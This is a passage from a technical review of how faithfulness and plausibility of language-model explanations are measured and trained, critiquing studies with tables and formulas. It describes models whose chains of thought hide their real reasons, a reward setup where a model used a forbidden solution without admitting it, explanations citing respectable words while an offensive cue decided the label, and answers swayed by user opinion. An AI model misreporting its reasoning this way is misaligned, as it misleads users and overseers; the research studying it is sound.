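Edited facts and planted tokens both give a model a reason it would not otherwise have had. Sun, Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2026) instead construct tasks in which the output reveals which intermediate computations must have taken place. In an invented example, a model is asked how many letters are in the name of Australia's capital. If it identifies the capital as Canberra, it should answer 8, and if it wrongly identifies it as Sydney, it should answer 6. A chain of thought that names Canberra and ends in 6 is probably unfaithful, unless the model miscounted.

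Such a test uses the model's own reasons, and researchers don't have to alter the model. But few questions have answers that distinguish the possible routes. For example, Haiku's two ways of adding 36 and 59 both give 95, so the answer doesn't distinguish them. Sun's main reservation is similarly that the known reasons are tied to particular tasks and constructions, so a metric that passes may not do as well elsewhere.

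*When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* collects nine tasks focused on cases where a chain of thought omits or misstates what drove the model's behaviour. Human reviewers and leading language models, even with carefully optimised prompts, often did no better than chance on these tasks.

Some researchers examine how metrics relate to each other without checking them against a known true reason. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) trains models on one metric to see whether others improve, but does not claim to test whether any of them is valid.

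### Varying plausibility and faithfulness separately

A metric with high diagnosticity may still partly measure plausibility. To find out how much, researchers have to vary plausibility and faithfulness independently, which requires two models and two explanations.

Take the two film classifiers, one that looks for "director" and one that looks for "moving". Explanation A is false of the first and true of the second, and explanation B is the other way round. Readers find A more plausible in both cases. Each explanation is true once and false once, so two differences separate the influences on a metric:

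effect of faithfulness = average of the two true explanations' scores − average of the two false ones' scores

plausibility component = average of A's two scores − average of B's two scores

The last metric in the table is invented.

| | Span agreement | Comprehensiveness | Mixed metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| "director" classifier: A (false) | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| "director" classifier: B (true) | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
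| "moving" classifier: A (true) | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| "moving" classifier: B (false) | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Diagnosticity | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of faithfulness | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Plausibility component | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

The mixed metric scores the true explanation higher both times, so it has perfect diagnosticity, but it also adds an average of 0.2 to A's score for being plausible. That bonus could greatly affect a comparison of two models whose explanations differ in style. Span agreement does not depend at all on what the model does, yet a researcher who tested it only on the "moving" classifier would find a diagnosticity of 1.

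Few of the designs above allow this calculation. The fact-checking pairs hold plausibility roughly constant, which helps to detect an effect of faithfulness but makes it impossible to measure how much plausibility contributes. In the analogy task, the unfaithful explanation is always the more conventional one, and with random importance scores it is usually the less plausible one. In both cases faithfulness and plausibility change together, so a single diagnosticity score can't separate their effects.

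*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) measures the plausibility of explanations separately from their fidelity, which it tests by altering the input. It uses image models with a planted shortcut and compares ways of training them to rely on the intended evidence. Two of these methods improved plausibility more consistently than fidelity. Another made models more robust to changes in the shortcut but lowered fidelity. So neither plausibility nor fidelity can be inferred from the other. But training affects both, and the experiment doesn't hold one fixed while changing the other, so it can't show how much of a fidelity score is due to plausibility.

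Planted shortcuts offer a simple test. If a model demonstrably follows an inserted token and ignores both "moving" and "from", then an explanation that cites "moving" is as unfaithful as one that cites "from". Any consistent difference between their scores therefore reflects plausibility.

Object counting comes closest to the full design with two models. The plausible explanation "apple and grape are fruits" and the absurd one "dog and grape are fruits" are each faithful to a different one of the two edited copies of the model. Scoring both explanations against both copies would give the four numbers the calculation needs, provided the edits worked equally well.

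## When a study reports a tradeoff between faithfulness and plausibility, what has it found?

To look for a tradeoff, researchers usually score explanations for both faithfulness and plausibility and check how the scores relate. If the scores move in opposite directions, more convincing explanations seem to be less accurate about the model. But if the faithfulness score also measures plausibility, the researchers are partly comparing plausibility with itself.

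### What a plausibility component does to a correlation

Let F be an explanation's true faithfulness and P its plausibility, each scaled to have a variance of 1, and let ρ be the correlation between them. A negative ρ is a tradeoff. Suppose a metric gives the score

S = F + λP

where λ is the size of the plausibility component relative to the effect of faithfulness. The covariance of S and P is ρ + λ, and the variance of S is 1 + λ² + 2λρ. The correlation that researchers measure between the score and plausibility is therefore

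r = (ρ + λ) / √(1 + λ² + 2λρ)

| True correlation (ρ) | Plausibility component (λ) | Measured correlation (r) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.29 |
| 0 | −0.3 | −0.29 |

A faithfulness metric that partly rewards plausibility can completely hide a real tradeoff between the two, or show a positive relationship where none exists, while one that penalizes plausibility can show a tradeoff that isn't there.

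For example, the invented mixed metric for the two film classifiers scored true explanations 0.5 higher on average than false ones, and plausible explanations 0.2 higher than implausible ones, so λ is 0.4. Each explanation was true of one classifier and false of the other, so ρ is zero. The metric's four scores still correlate with plausibility at 0.37.

Hint tests can act like a metric with a negative λ, because the more plausible chains of thought tend to leave out the hint. A researcher who used only these tests would find that plausible explanations were less faithful, largely because of the choice of cues.

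If researchers knew λ, they could work backwards to the true correlation:

ρ = −λ(1 − r²) + r√[1 − λ²(1 − r²)]

For example, a measured correlation of zero means that ρ = −λ. Unfortunately, λ is unknown for most metrics.

Random error in the score adds variance under the square root in the formula for r, which pulls the measured correlation towards zero without changing its sign. A correlation near zero may therefore mean that faithfulness and plausibility are unrelated, or that the measurements were too noisy to show a relationship.

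### Shared causes

Even if a faithfulness metric has no plausibility component, its scores can show a misleading correlation with plausibility scores when a third factor affects both. For example, if model size correlates with faithfulness at 0.9 and with plausibility at 0.8, and nothing else connects faithfulness and plausibility, they will correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

Accuracy could have the same effect, because a more accurate model more often has a sensible reason to report. But higher accuracy doesn't always help. Chen and colleagues tested models on general-knowledge questions and on guessing which of two replies to a post people preferred. The models were less accurate on the replies (66.7% versus 75.9%), but their explanations predicted their answers to related questions more precisely (89.0% versus 79.8%).

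As an explanation gets longer, its plausibility and faithfulness scores can rise together until plausibility starts to fall. Suppose annotators marked four words in a text. A model that cites two of them has a span agreement of 0.67, and one that cites all four scores 1. If the model cites those four and four others, its span agreement falls back to 0.67. Comprehensiveness will usually keep rising, because the researchers remove more of the text each time. The apparent tradeoff between four and eight words comes only from the number of words cited.

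It also matters whether researchers compare different models or different explanations from one model. The scores in this invented example are out of 100.

| Model | Plain prompt: faithfulness | Plain prompt: plausibility | Persuasive prompt: faithfulness | Persuasive prompt: plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20 | 30 | 15 | 40 |
| Medium | 50 | 50 | 45 | 60 |
| Large | 80 | 70 | 75 | 80 |

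The persuasive prompt raises plausibility by 10 points and lowers faithfulness by 5 for every model, but the correlation between plausibility and faithfulness across all six pairs of scores is 0.92. Someone would face a tradeoff when choosing a prompt for any of the models, but not when choosing a model.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos et al., 2026) makes both comparisons. The researchers asked ten open models to label a text, make the smallest edit that would change their label, and then label the edited version. The edit serves as an explanation because it implies that the label depended on the changed words. The researchers call an edit faithful if the label does change. They measure agreement with people by the share of edits that fall on words annotators had marked.

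Both measures rose with model size, with rank correlations of 0.87 for faithfulness and 0.78 for agreement. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model's edits changed its own label 4% of the time and the largest model's 89%, while the share of edits that fell on marked words rose from 33% to 50%. But a large model could do well on both measures without any special information about itself, because it can rewrite a review so that any reader, including the model itself, would call it negative.

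One of the prompts told the model to list the words that had caused its label and to change only those. Compared with a plain prompt, it raised agreement with annotators in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that it also lowered faithfulness. Faithfulness was lower in 13 of the 20 combinations than with a prompt that kept the model's first answer in the conversation. But it was lower than with the plain prompt in only 9 of the 20, and on average it was slightly higher (62.9%, compared with 61.8%).

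The three largest Qwen models appear to show a tradeoff, since agreement rose and faithfulness fell on both datasets. With the 32-billion-parameter model, for example, agreement on film reviews rose from 0.43 to 0.60 and the share of changed labels fell from 92% to 82%. But the edits also shrank, from about 26% of the text to 10%, and a smaller edit is less likely to change a label even if it targets the right words. The largest Llama model improved on both measures.

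### Positive correlations between models

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, report that more plausible explanations are also more faithful. Their measure uses activation patching, a way of finding which of a model's internal states affect its output. It takes three runs:

1. The model reads the original input, and the researchers save its internal states.
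2. The model reads an altered input that should lead to a different answer.
3. The model reads the altered input again, but the researchers replace one internal state with the saved version.

The effect of that state is the probability of the original answer in the third run minus its probability in the second. The researchers repeat this for different text positions and every layer of the model, then do the same for the words of the explanation. Their score is the cosine similarity between the two sets of effects, so it is 1 if the same states matter to the answer and the explanation in the same proportions.

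Yeo and colleagues tested six versions of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, in three sizes with and without instruction tuning. GPT-4o rated the plausibility of the explanations. Faithfulness and plausibility scores correlated positively on both datasets they compared, e-SNLI and ComVE, but they urge caution because the sample is small.

The published results suggest that accuracy is a shared cause of faithfulness and plausibility scores. Across the six models, the faithfulness score correlates with accuracy at 0.98 on e-SNLI and 0.85 on ComVE. If plausibility correlated with accuracy at 0.9, accuracy alone would produce correlations of 0.88 and 0.76 between faithfulness and plausibility.

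The choice of metric probably also matters. Yeo and colleagues also scored the models with CC-SHAP, which makes a similar comparison for the input words alone. The correlation between those scores and accuracy is only 0.05 on e-SNLI and 0.14 on ComVE. A study that used CC-SHAP alone might well have found little relationship between faithfulness and plausibility.

GPT-4o's ratings also mix faithfulness and plausibility. One of the six rating questions was whether the explanation accurately reflected the model's decision-making. GPT-4o couldn't check this, because it saw only the multiple-choice question, the model's answer and explanation, and some human explanations for reference.

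Individual explanations can score well on activation patching without making sense. For example, a sentence describes two girls in a room with blue curtains, and the model is asked whether the curtains are red. It correctly answers no, but its explanation is that the sentence gives no information about the curtains' colour. This explanation scores 0.74. The method compares where in the model the answer and the explanation come from, and the score doesn't depend on whether the explanation is true.

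In *LExT*, Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025) plot six language models by faithfulness and plausibility on two sets of medical questions, and describe the result as showing tradeoffs. But the two scores tend to rise together across the models, with correlations of 0.37 on QPain and 0.79 on PubMedQA. Some models do score much higher for plausibility than for faithfulness. On QPain, for example, BioMistral scores 0.77 for plausibility and 0.24 for faithfulness. These scores are on different scales, and the gap between them would be a tradeoff only if raising one lowered the other.

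The faithfulness score in *LExT* has three components:

- **Question answering.** A larger model writes questions based on the explanation, and the explained model says whether the explanation answers them. This measures how clear and informative the explanation is.
- **Counterfactual stability.** A larger model rewrites the explanation to support the opposite answer, and the explained model answers again after reading it. It gets the highest score if it switches. This measures how easily an explanation sways the model, which says little about whether its own explanation was true.
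- **Contextual faithfulness.** The model names five important words, and the researchers remove them. The model gets credit for then saying that it lacks information. This is the closest of the three to an erasure test, but it favours models that often answer "Unknown". Meditron, which has this habit according to Shailya and colleagues, has the second-highest score on QPain.

Shailya and colleagues describe the overall faithfulness score as the average of its components, but in 11 of the 12 published results it equals the average of only two of them, counterfactual stability and contextual faithfulness. A model could therefore score highly by following whatever explanation it reads and readily admitting that it lacks information, even if its own explanations misrepresented its decisions.

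Other researchers have nevertheless used the score to measure faithfulness. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) used it and one other metric to choose which self-explanations to include as examples in prompts. They found that faithfulness metrics can disagree substantially.

*LExT* also combines faithfulness (F) and plausibility (P) into a single measure of trustworthiness, which simplifies to 2PF / (P + F). An explanation with perfect faithfulness and a plausibility of 0.2 scores 0.33, while an explanation with 0.4 on both scores 0.4. A perfectly faithful explanation can therefore score lower than a much less faithful one that is more plausible.

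### Correlations near zero

Chen and colleagues compared explanations of the same question, which removes any effect of the question's difficulty. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each wrote one explanation before answering and one afterwards, giving four per question. People rated the plausibility of each explanation by judging its factual correctness and logical coherence. The correlation between these ratings and precision, calculated separately for each question, averaged 0.012.

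Different people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.388, so Chen and colleagues argue that noise in the annotations can't explain a result so close to zero. They conclude that training models to win human approval may not make their explanations more precise.

That is a reasonable conclusion about precision, but the result is harder to interpret as evidence about faithfulness. Precision probably also rewards plausibility, because an explanation with correct facts will predict many of the answers given by a model that is usually right. If λ were 0.3, a measured correlation of 0.012 would imply a true correlation of about −0.29.

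The precision scores were also noisy, and agreement between people who rate plausibility doesn't measure that noise. Each explanation's score depended on only about six related questions. With a true precision of 80%, six questions give a standard error of about 16 percentage points, while the four kinds of explanation differed by at most 7 points on average. The study could therefore have missed a moderate relationship in either direction.

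*ICE* (2026) reports a similar result for comparisons within a model. It measured how well highlighted words matched human rationales on e-SNLI, and edited the input to measure how faithful the highlights were. The correlations between the two scores ranged from −0.018 to 0.033 across three models and two explanation methods, with 351 to 493 examples each.

Those samples are large enough to make a strong correlation between the measured scores unlikely. But the faithfulness scores in *ICE* can depend heavily on the type of edit. For one Llama model on e-SNLI, explanations based on attention succeeded 86.4% of the time when the researchers deleted words and 42.6% when they replaced them with other text, where about 50% is close to random. If the scores vary this much with the method, the true correlation could easily be stronger than the measured one.

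### Do English explanations trade faithfulness for plausibility?

Banerjee and colleagues make a more direct claim. They machine-translated examples from e-SNLI, FEVER and the hate-speech dataset HateXplain into Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B labelled each text, copied one to three short passages from it as evidence, and wrote a brief explanation. The researchers asked for the explanation in either the text's language or English, and kept everything else the same.

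This is a good design for finding a tradeoff because it compares the same model on the same texts. Accuracy never differed by more than 0.01 between the two versions. The table shows the results for the 24 combinations of dataset, language and model when the models explained their answers in English.

| Measure | Rose | Fell |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0 | 24 |
| Sufficiency (higher means the evidence alone preserves the label more often) | 24 | 0 |
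| Span agreement | 16 | 8 |

The fall in comprehensiveness is hard to dismiss. The most extreme case was Qwen on FEVER in Hindi, where masking the evidence changed the label 57.9% of the time with Hindi explanations and 10.1% with English ones. Rewording the prompts and asking for the explanation before the evidence barely changed the pattern.

The evidence that plausibility rose is much weaker. Span agreement rose in six of eight comparisons on both e-SNLI and FEVER, and in four of eight on HateXplain. If there were a tradeoff between faithfulness and plausibility, we would expect larger falls in comprehensiveness to go with larger rises in agreement, but the correlation between the two changes is 0.04. For Qwen on FEVER in Chinese, comprehensiveness fell by 0.431 and agreement also fell, by 0.057. For Llama on e-SNLI in Chinese, agreement rose by 0.250 while comprehensiveness fell by only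 0.062.

Banerjee and colleagues asked people to rate how convincing a sample of the explanations was. They report that these ratings correlated with span agreement, but they don't say whether the English explanations were rated higher.

The study also doesn't report or control for how many words the models cited. If the models cited fewer words when they explained their answers in English, masking those words would remove less of the text, which alone could lower comprehensiveness. This can't be the whole explanation, because citing fewer words would normally lower sufficiency too, and sufficiency rose.

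Banerjee and colleagues interpret lower comprehensiveness together with higher sufficiency as a sign of rationalisation after the fact. In their view, the cited words make a neat summary that supports the label, but the model was relying on something else.

A true explanation can produce the same combination if the text contains the evidence twice. Suppose the film classifier is given "The director of this film is a director to watch", and the explanation cites only the first "director". The label stays the same when that word is masked, because the other one is still there, and also when only that word is kept. The explanation has the lowest possible comprehensiveness and the highest possible sufficiency, but the word it cites is a real reason for the label.

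Another possibility is that asking for English made the labels steadier. Suppose a model keeps its label 30% of the time after heavy masking, whichever words the researchers mask. Its comprehensiveness is 0.7 and its sufficiency is 0.3. If that rate rises to 40%, comprehensiveness falls to 0.6 and sufficiency rises to 0.4, even though the choice of evidence is no better or worse.

The published scores fit this pattern fairly well. If labels survived masking equally often whichever words were masked, comprehensiveness and sufficiency would add up to 1, and in 47 of the 54 published pairs they add up to between 0.85 and 1. On average, comprehensiveness fell by 0.143 and sufficiency rose by 0.099. Steadier labels could account for the rise in sufficiency and about 0.1 of the fall in comprehensiveness, which leaves a fall of about 0.04. More than half of that remainder comes from Qwen on FEVER.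 Masking the same number of random words in both versions would show how much label stability had changed.

The paper's main worked example doesn't show a tradeoff either. Banerjee and colleagues call cases "deceptive" when span agreement rises and comprehensiveness falls, and they report that about 41% of Qwen's e-SNLI results fit this description. In the example, a Hindi text describes a woman who took an umbrella because it was raining. When Qwen explained its answer in Hindi, it cited both the rain and the umbrella, and masking them changed the label. When it explained in English, it cited only the rain, and masking that had no effect.

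But span agreement in this example fell from 0.67 to 0.50, so both scores got worse. The researchers also masked two passages in the Hindi version and only one in the other. Masking only one might have left the label unchanged in Hindi too. In a nearly identical example in the appendix, Qwen cites the same two passages whichever language it explains in.

Banerjee and colleagues recommend checking explanations in the language of the input. That advice doesn't depend on a tradeoff, because comprehensiveness fell whether or not agreement rose.

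### When the true reason is one that people reject

These problems don't rule out a real tradeoff. If people won't accept a model's actual reason for its output, a faithful explanation has to be less convincing than a plausible false one.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that wrongly labels a film review negative. The review calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and says the writer was "only disappointed that it's so short". In the training data, "Iran" went with negative reviews more often than "disappointed" did, and changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would make the label positive. People tend to avoid giving a reason like "Iran" because it is offensive and reveals a prejudice, whereas citing "disappointed" makes the error sound like an innocent mistake.

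Jacovi and Goldberg then suppose that the system has two parts, one that selects words and another that labels the review from those words alone. If the first part learned to select the words people would mark, it could classify the review as negative because of "Iran" and pass on only "disappointed". The second part does use the word it receives, but the explanation leaves out the word that determined the label. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore regard making explanations plausible as an ethical problem. The user wants an explanation that helps them understand the decision, but such a system is built to produce one that justifies it.

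The bail classifier creates the same conflict, because any honest explanation of it would have had to mention race.

Ordinary mistakes can also create a conflict between faithfulness and plausibility. If a model multiplies two numbers wrongly, a faithful explanation includes the error, and a reader who notices it will find the explanation less convincing. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that models may instead give a coherent but misleading justification for a wrong answer.

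The true reason for a system's label may also be meaningless to people. Jacovi and Goldberg tested real two-part systems by training another classifier to guess a system's label from only the positions of the selected words. On film reviews, it was right 69% of the time for one system and 54% for another, compared with 50% by chance. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this doesn't prove the systems used the positions. But if one did, a faithful explanation would have to include the positions of the selected words, and few people would find those a good reason to call a review positive.

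The severity of the tradeoff depends on what people mean by "plausible". Banerjee and colleagues asked raters how convincingly an explanation justified the label. "The review mentions Iran" is a terrible justification, but someone who knows that classifiers pick up prejudices from their training data might easily believe it was the model's reason. The tradeoff is therefore strongest when raters judge whether the reason supports the answer, and could disappear when they judge whether the model is likely to have used it.

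A real tradeoff may also barely show up in a correlation. Suppose a model has a respectable reason for 80% of its decisions and relies on something objectionable for the other 20%. An explanation system that always gives the model's real reason is faithful every time and plausible 80% of the time. For a system that always gives a respectable reason, those figures are reversed. Choosing between the two systems means giving up 20 percentage points of one property to gain 20 of the other.

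If researchers study only one of these systems, they can't find a correlation, because one of the two properties never varies. If they combine equal numbers of explanations from both, the correlation is only −0.11. Noise or a small plausibility component in the faithfulness metric could easily hide it, even though faithfulness and plausibility conflict completely in a fifth of the decisions. A better test would use only decisions that the researchers know were made for an objectionable reason, and compare how people rate the true explanation and a respectable false one.

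The conflict also depends on the model. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* notes that a higher fidelity score shows only that the explanation better captures the model's current decision process, so improving the explanation can't remove the conflict. But if developers stopped the classifier from relying on "Iran", so that its label depended on "disappointed", the faithful explanation would also be the plausible one. Brandl and Eberle's results suggest that this is possible with ordinary models and tasks, since masking the words that people had marked as evidence strongly affected the models' predictions.

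## What improves when a model is trained to score higher on faithfulness?

Some researchers now train models to produce explanations that score higher on faithfulness metrics. If these scores depend partly on plausibility, some or all of the improvement may come from the explanations becoming more plausible rather than more faithful.

The invented mixed metric for the film classifiers shows how this can happen. It gives 0.2 to an explanation that is false and unconvincing, and adds 0.5 if the explanation is true and 0.2 if it is plausible. Suppose a system explains the "director" classifier's labels by citing "from", which scores 0.2. Training could raise that score in three ways:

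- The system learns to cite "director". The score rises to 0.7, and the explanation is now true.
- The system learns to cite the moving performance. The score rises to 0.4, and the explanation is still false.
- The system learns to cite the moving performance, and training also changes the classifier so that it looks for "moving". The score rises to 0.9. The explanation is true, but of a different classifier.

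Citing the performance is probably the easiest to learn, because human writing contains many such explanations and the system needs no information about the classifier. Changing the classifier as well raises the score the most. This can easily happen in a language model that explains itself, because the same weights produce the answers and the explanations.

### Training on human preferences

Training on human preferences rewards plausibility directly. Developers often use a reward model, which has learned to score responses roughly as people would. Its only inputs are the prompt and the response, so it has no information about how the model being trained reached its answer.

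*Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) tested the consequences with algebra problems. Each prompt included the solution and an instruction not to use it. The reward model gave correct answers high scores, but lower ones if the reasoning mentioned using the solution. A model could therefore get the highest score by using the solution without mentioning it.

The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B write 16 responses to each problem and kept the one with the highest reward. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that admitted using the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Some of the extra accuracy may have come from better algebra. But they also trained the model on the reward model's preferences and compared its answers with and without the forbidden information, both on the algebra problems and on a task about gender stereotypes. In 7 of 8 comparisons, the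 information affected the answers more after training, without a matching increase in admissions.

The remedy was to give the reward model an input showing whether the answer changed when the forbidden information was missing. This made misleading explanations less common and made the reward depend partly on the model's behaviour, as most faithfulness metrics do.

### Training the classifier to fit its explanation

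An early attempt to balance faithfulness, plausibility and accuracy came from Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2021), in *UNIREX*. Their system has a classifier and an extractor, which scores how important each word is. Training minimises a weighted sum of three penalties:

loss = L(task) + a × L(faithfulness) + b × L(plausibility)

The first penalty is for wrong labels, the second is for low comprehensiveness and poor sufficiency, and the third is for departing from the words annotators marked. The weights a and b set how much the second and third count.

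When the classifier and extractor are separate models, the extractor learns only from the annotators' marks. The faithfulness penalty changes the classifier so that its labels come to depend on the words the extractor picks. In the film example, this would turn the "director" classifier into one that relies on "moving". This is a legitimate way to get explanations that are both faithful and plausible, if the developer is willing to change the model. But it doesn't show whether explanations of an existing model have become more accurate.

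The table shows how far the classifier can adapt. For each row, the researchers trained a classifier of film-review sentences to depend on the words listed there. Agreement with annotators is on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Words cited | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Agreement with annotators | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.171 | 0.327 | 44.9 | 94.1% |
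| Words that annotators marked | 0.232 | 0.249 | 100 | 93.8% |
| Words that annotators left unmarked | 0.242 | 0.357 | 20.5 | 93.5% |
| Words chosen by a gradient-based method | 0.292 | 0.171 | 48.1 | 93.0% |
| Words chosen by a separate trained extractor | 0.319 | 0.167 | 85.8 | 93.8% |

The same gradient-based method had a comprehensiveness of only 0.119 on an ordinary classifier. After training, random words had better comprehensiveness than that, although their sufficiency was worse. Nothing in a text indicates which words a random method will choose, so the trained classifier had probably just become more sensitive to missing words.

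Chan and colleagues measured faithfulness, plausibility and accuracy with automatic scores, but they had also trained the model to improve those scores. They also ran a small user study, in which people rated the trained extractor's highlights 3.96 out of 5, almost the same as the annotators' highlights (4.00). Another system's highlights closely matched the annotators' but were rated only 2.97, because the system often gave the wrong label while its highlights supported the right one.

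In its main result, UNIREX beat the strongest competing methods by an average of 32.9% on a composite of faithfulness, plausibility and accuracy, so the figure doesn't measure the gain in faithfulness alone. Among the methods trained for plausibility, two competitors scored higher than UNIREX on faithfulness but lower on the composite because they were less accurate. There was also a modest tradeoff among UNIREX's own versions, since one trained for plausibility but not faithfulness was the most plausible and accurate but the least faithful. On the film-review sentences, adding the faithfulness penalty raised comprehensiveness from 0.142 to 0.319 and lowered accuracy from 94.9% to 93.8%.

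### Training on constructed explanations

No true explanations of a language model's behavior are available for it to imitate, so Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka constructed ones that were likely to be faithful in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025). They masked each word of a text in turn and found the one whose removal most reduced the model's confidence in its label. They then trained the model to explain itself in one of three styles: naming that word, repeating the text with the word blanked out, or replacing the word to change the label. They counted an explanation as faithful if the edit it implied changed the label.

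Two sizes of Tulu 2, an open model, were trained on three classification tasks. Faithfulness scores rose in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and explanation style. For the larger model on social-media posts, they rose from 0.140 to 0.255 for naming a word and from 0.303 to 0.595 for replacing one. The constructed explanations scored only about 0.3 for naming a word, since removing a single word often isn't enough to change a label.

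The improvement also carried over between styles of explanation. On the social-media posts, for example, a model that had learned only to name the word also got better at blanking out and replacing words, which suggests that it had learned more than a format. But all three tests measure whether an edit changes the label, which is also how the researchers found the words for training. A model could do well by learning which words usually matter. The most common words in the successful explanations included "not", "good", "hate" and "sad", which a person could have picked without seeing the model. Doi and colleagues didn't measure plausibility and left simulatability to future work.

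They report no significant drop in accuracy, but in their published figures, accuracy on sentence pairs fell in all six trained models, by 2 to 16 percentage points. On news topics, two of the six lost about 22 points.

A less certain model may change its label more easily no matter which word is missing, which would raise the faithfulness score. The baseline fits this explanation, since training on the correct news topics raised accuracy to about 90% and lowered faithfulness in all six comparisons. But it can't explain everything, because on the social-media posts faithfulness rose in every case and accuracy rose in five of six. Masking random words would again show how much of the gain in faithfulness came from less stable labels.

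### Rewarding explanations that mention what mattered

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used reinforcement learning on the mention test. They insert a word or a biased hint into a prompt and record whether the model's answer changes. The model then writes 16 explanations, and each earns

reward = 1 if it mentions the insertion and the insertion changed the answer, or if neither is true; otherwise 0

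Training makes explanations with above-average rewards more likely. The researchers balanced the data so that half of the insertions changed the answer. Mentioning every insertion therefore earns no more than mentioning none.

They evaluated the result with the phi-CCT, the correlation between whether an insertion mattered and whether the explanation mentioned it. This is nearly the same as the training signal. If explanations mention half of the insertions in balanced data,

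phi-CCT = 2 × average reward − 1

For random insertions, the phi-CCT rose from near zero to 0.536 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.404 for Qwen3 8B. On the assumption above, 0.536 means Llama's explanations were right about the insertion 77% of the time. The paper also reports 0.664 and 0.607 for biased hints, but it gives identical figures for a different experiment, so the results for random insertions are safer to rely on.

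In that other experiment, the models learned to reply "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. For random insertions, the correlation between Llama's replies and the truth rose from −0.013 to 0.537. Yet Llama still omitted the words it had correctly identified from its explanations, and often said those words had no effect. Rewarding mentions directly did change the explanations.

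It's harder to say what the models learned about themselves. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model says Jordan wants to be helpful. Adding the word "secretly" changes the model's answer to Jordan wanting to take credit. Anyone could guess that "secretly" matters, so a model could earn many rewards by mentioning the words people would expect to matter. The best evidence that the models learned more than this is that Llama, after training only on random insertions, scored 0.178 on biased hints. But Qwen showed no such transfer, and neither model showed transfer from biased hints to random insertions.

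Cheah and colleagues checked that the models weren't just copying more of the prompt, and found that explanations became shorter, which reduces the risk of mentioning something irrelevant. They didn't measure plausibility or accuracy after training. They used the original model's answers to label which insertions mattered, and acknowledge that some of the gain may come from the model's decisions shifting to fit those labels.

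### Rewarding explanations that help a simulator

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train a model by rewarding chains of thought that let a second model, the simulator, predict the first model's answer to a changed input. In one set of experiments, the original prompt contains a cue, such as the user's opinion, and the simulator has to predict what the model would answer without the cue. The model also rewrites its unsuccessful chains of thought to say that the cue influenced its answer, and is trained on the rewrites that let the simulator predict correctly.

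On sentence pairs, the simulator detected 12% of cue-driven answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. The improvement extended to cues held out of training, but barely to cues that argue against an answer, even when training included them. A combined measure of detections and false alarms rose only from 53% to 57% for these cues, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer.

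In one prompt, the user asks whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut and suggests that it wasn't. Before training, the model noted the user's opinion and agreed, but justified its answer by calling the act minor and didn't admit to being influenced. After training, it argued that the act was inconsiderate and then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." The new reasoning is almost certainly a worse justification of the answer, but in it the model discloses the influence that changed its answer. Hase and Potts didn't measure plausibility, so we don't know how often training had this effect.

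When the changed inputs were ordinary related questions, the simulator's predictions improved by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the simulator improved even without access to the chain of thought. The model's answers had become easier to predict without its reasoning becoming more informative. Task accuracy usually fell by 1 or 2 points, but the researchers expect that also rewarding correct answers could prevent this.

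The training signal and the main evaluation both measure how well a simulator predicts the model. *Self-CTRL* (2026) defines a good explanation as one that helps a simulator do this, and derives a training objective from that definition. A higher score is then an improvement by definition, but in how well the explanation supports prediction.

### Training on one metric and testing on others

*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* tests whether training a model to score higher on one faithfulness metric also improves its scores on the others. In its procedure, FaithMATE, the researchers score 40 chains of thought for each question with a single metric. They then train the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one, and score the trained model on every metric.

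The experiments used Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with science questions from OpenBookQA and logic questions from LogiQA. Four of the six metrics are the corruption tests: Early Answering, Adding Mistakes, Paraphrasing and Filler Tokens. The fifth, CC-SHAP, was used only for testing because it took about five minutes per example. The sixth makes the model unlearn each reasoning step in turn and counts how often the answer changes.

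| Metric used for training | Metrics used for testing | Dataset | Scores that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One corruption test | The other corruption tests | OpenBookQA | 45 of 72 |
| One corruption test | The other corruption tests | LogiQA | 51 of 72 |
| One corruption test | Unlearning | Both | 40 of 48 |
| Unlearning | Corruption tests and CC-SHAP | OpenBookQA | 24 of 30 |
| Unlearning | Corruption tests and CC-SHAP | LogiQA | 23 of 25 |

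If training on one corruption test had no systematic effect on the others, about 36 of 72 scores should improve. The actual counts are higher, but only slightly on OpenBookQA. The researchers conclude that unlearning is the more reliable training target. However, the last row leaves out a Llama run in which all four corruption scores fell, and including it gives 24 of 30. The gains were small, averaging 0.013 for imitation and 0.020 for preference training, on metrics that mostly run from −1 to 1.

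Training on Adding Mistakes lowered the Paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 runs. The researchers suggest this is because Paraphrasing rewards answers that stay the same when the chain of thought changes, while the other corruption tests reward answers that change.

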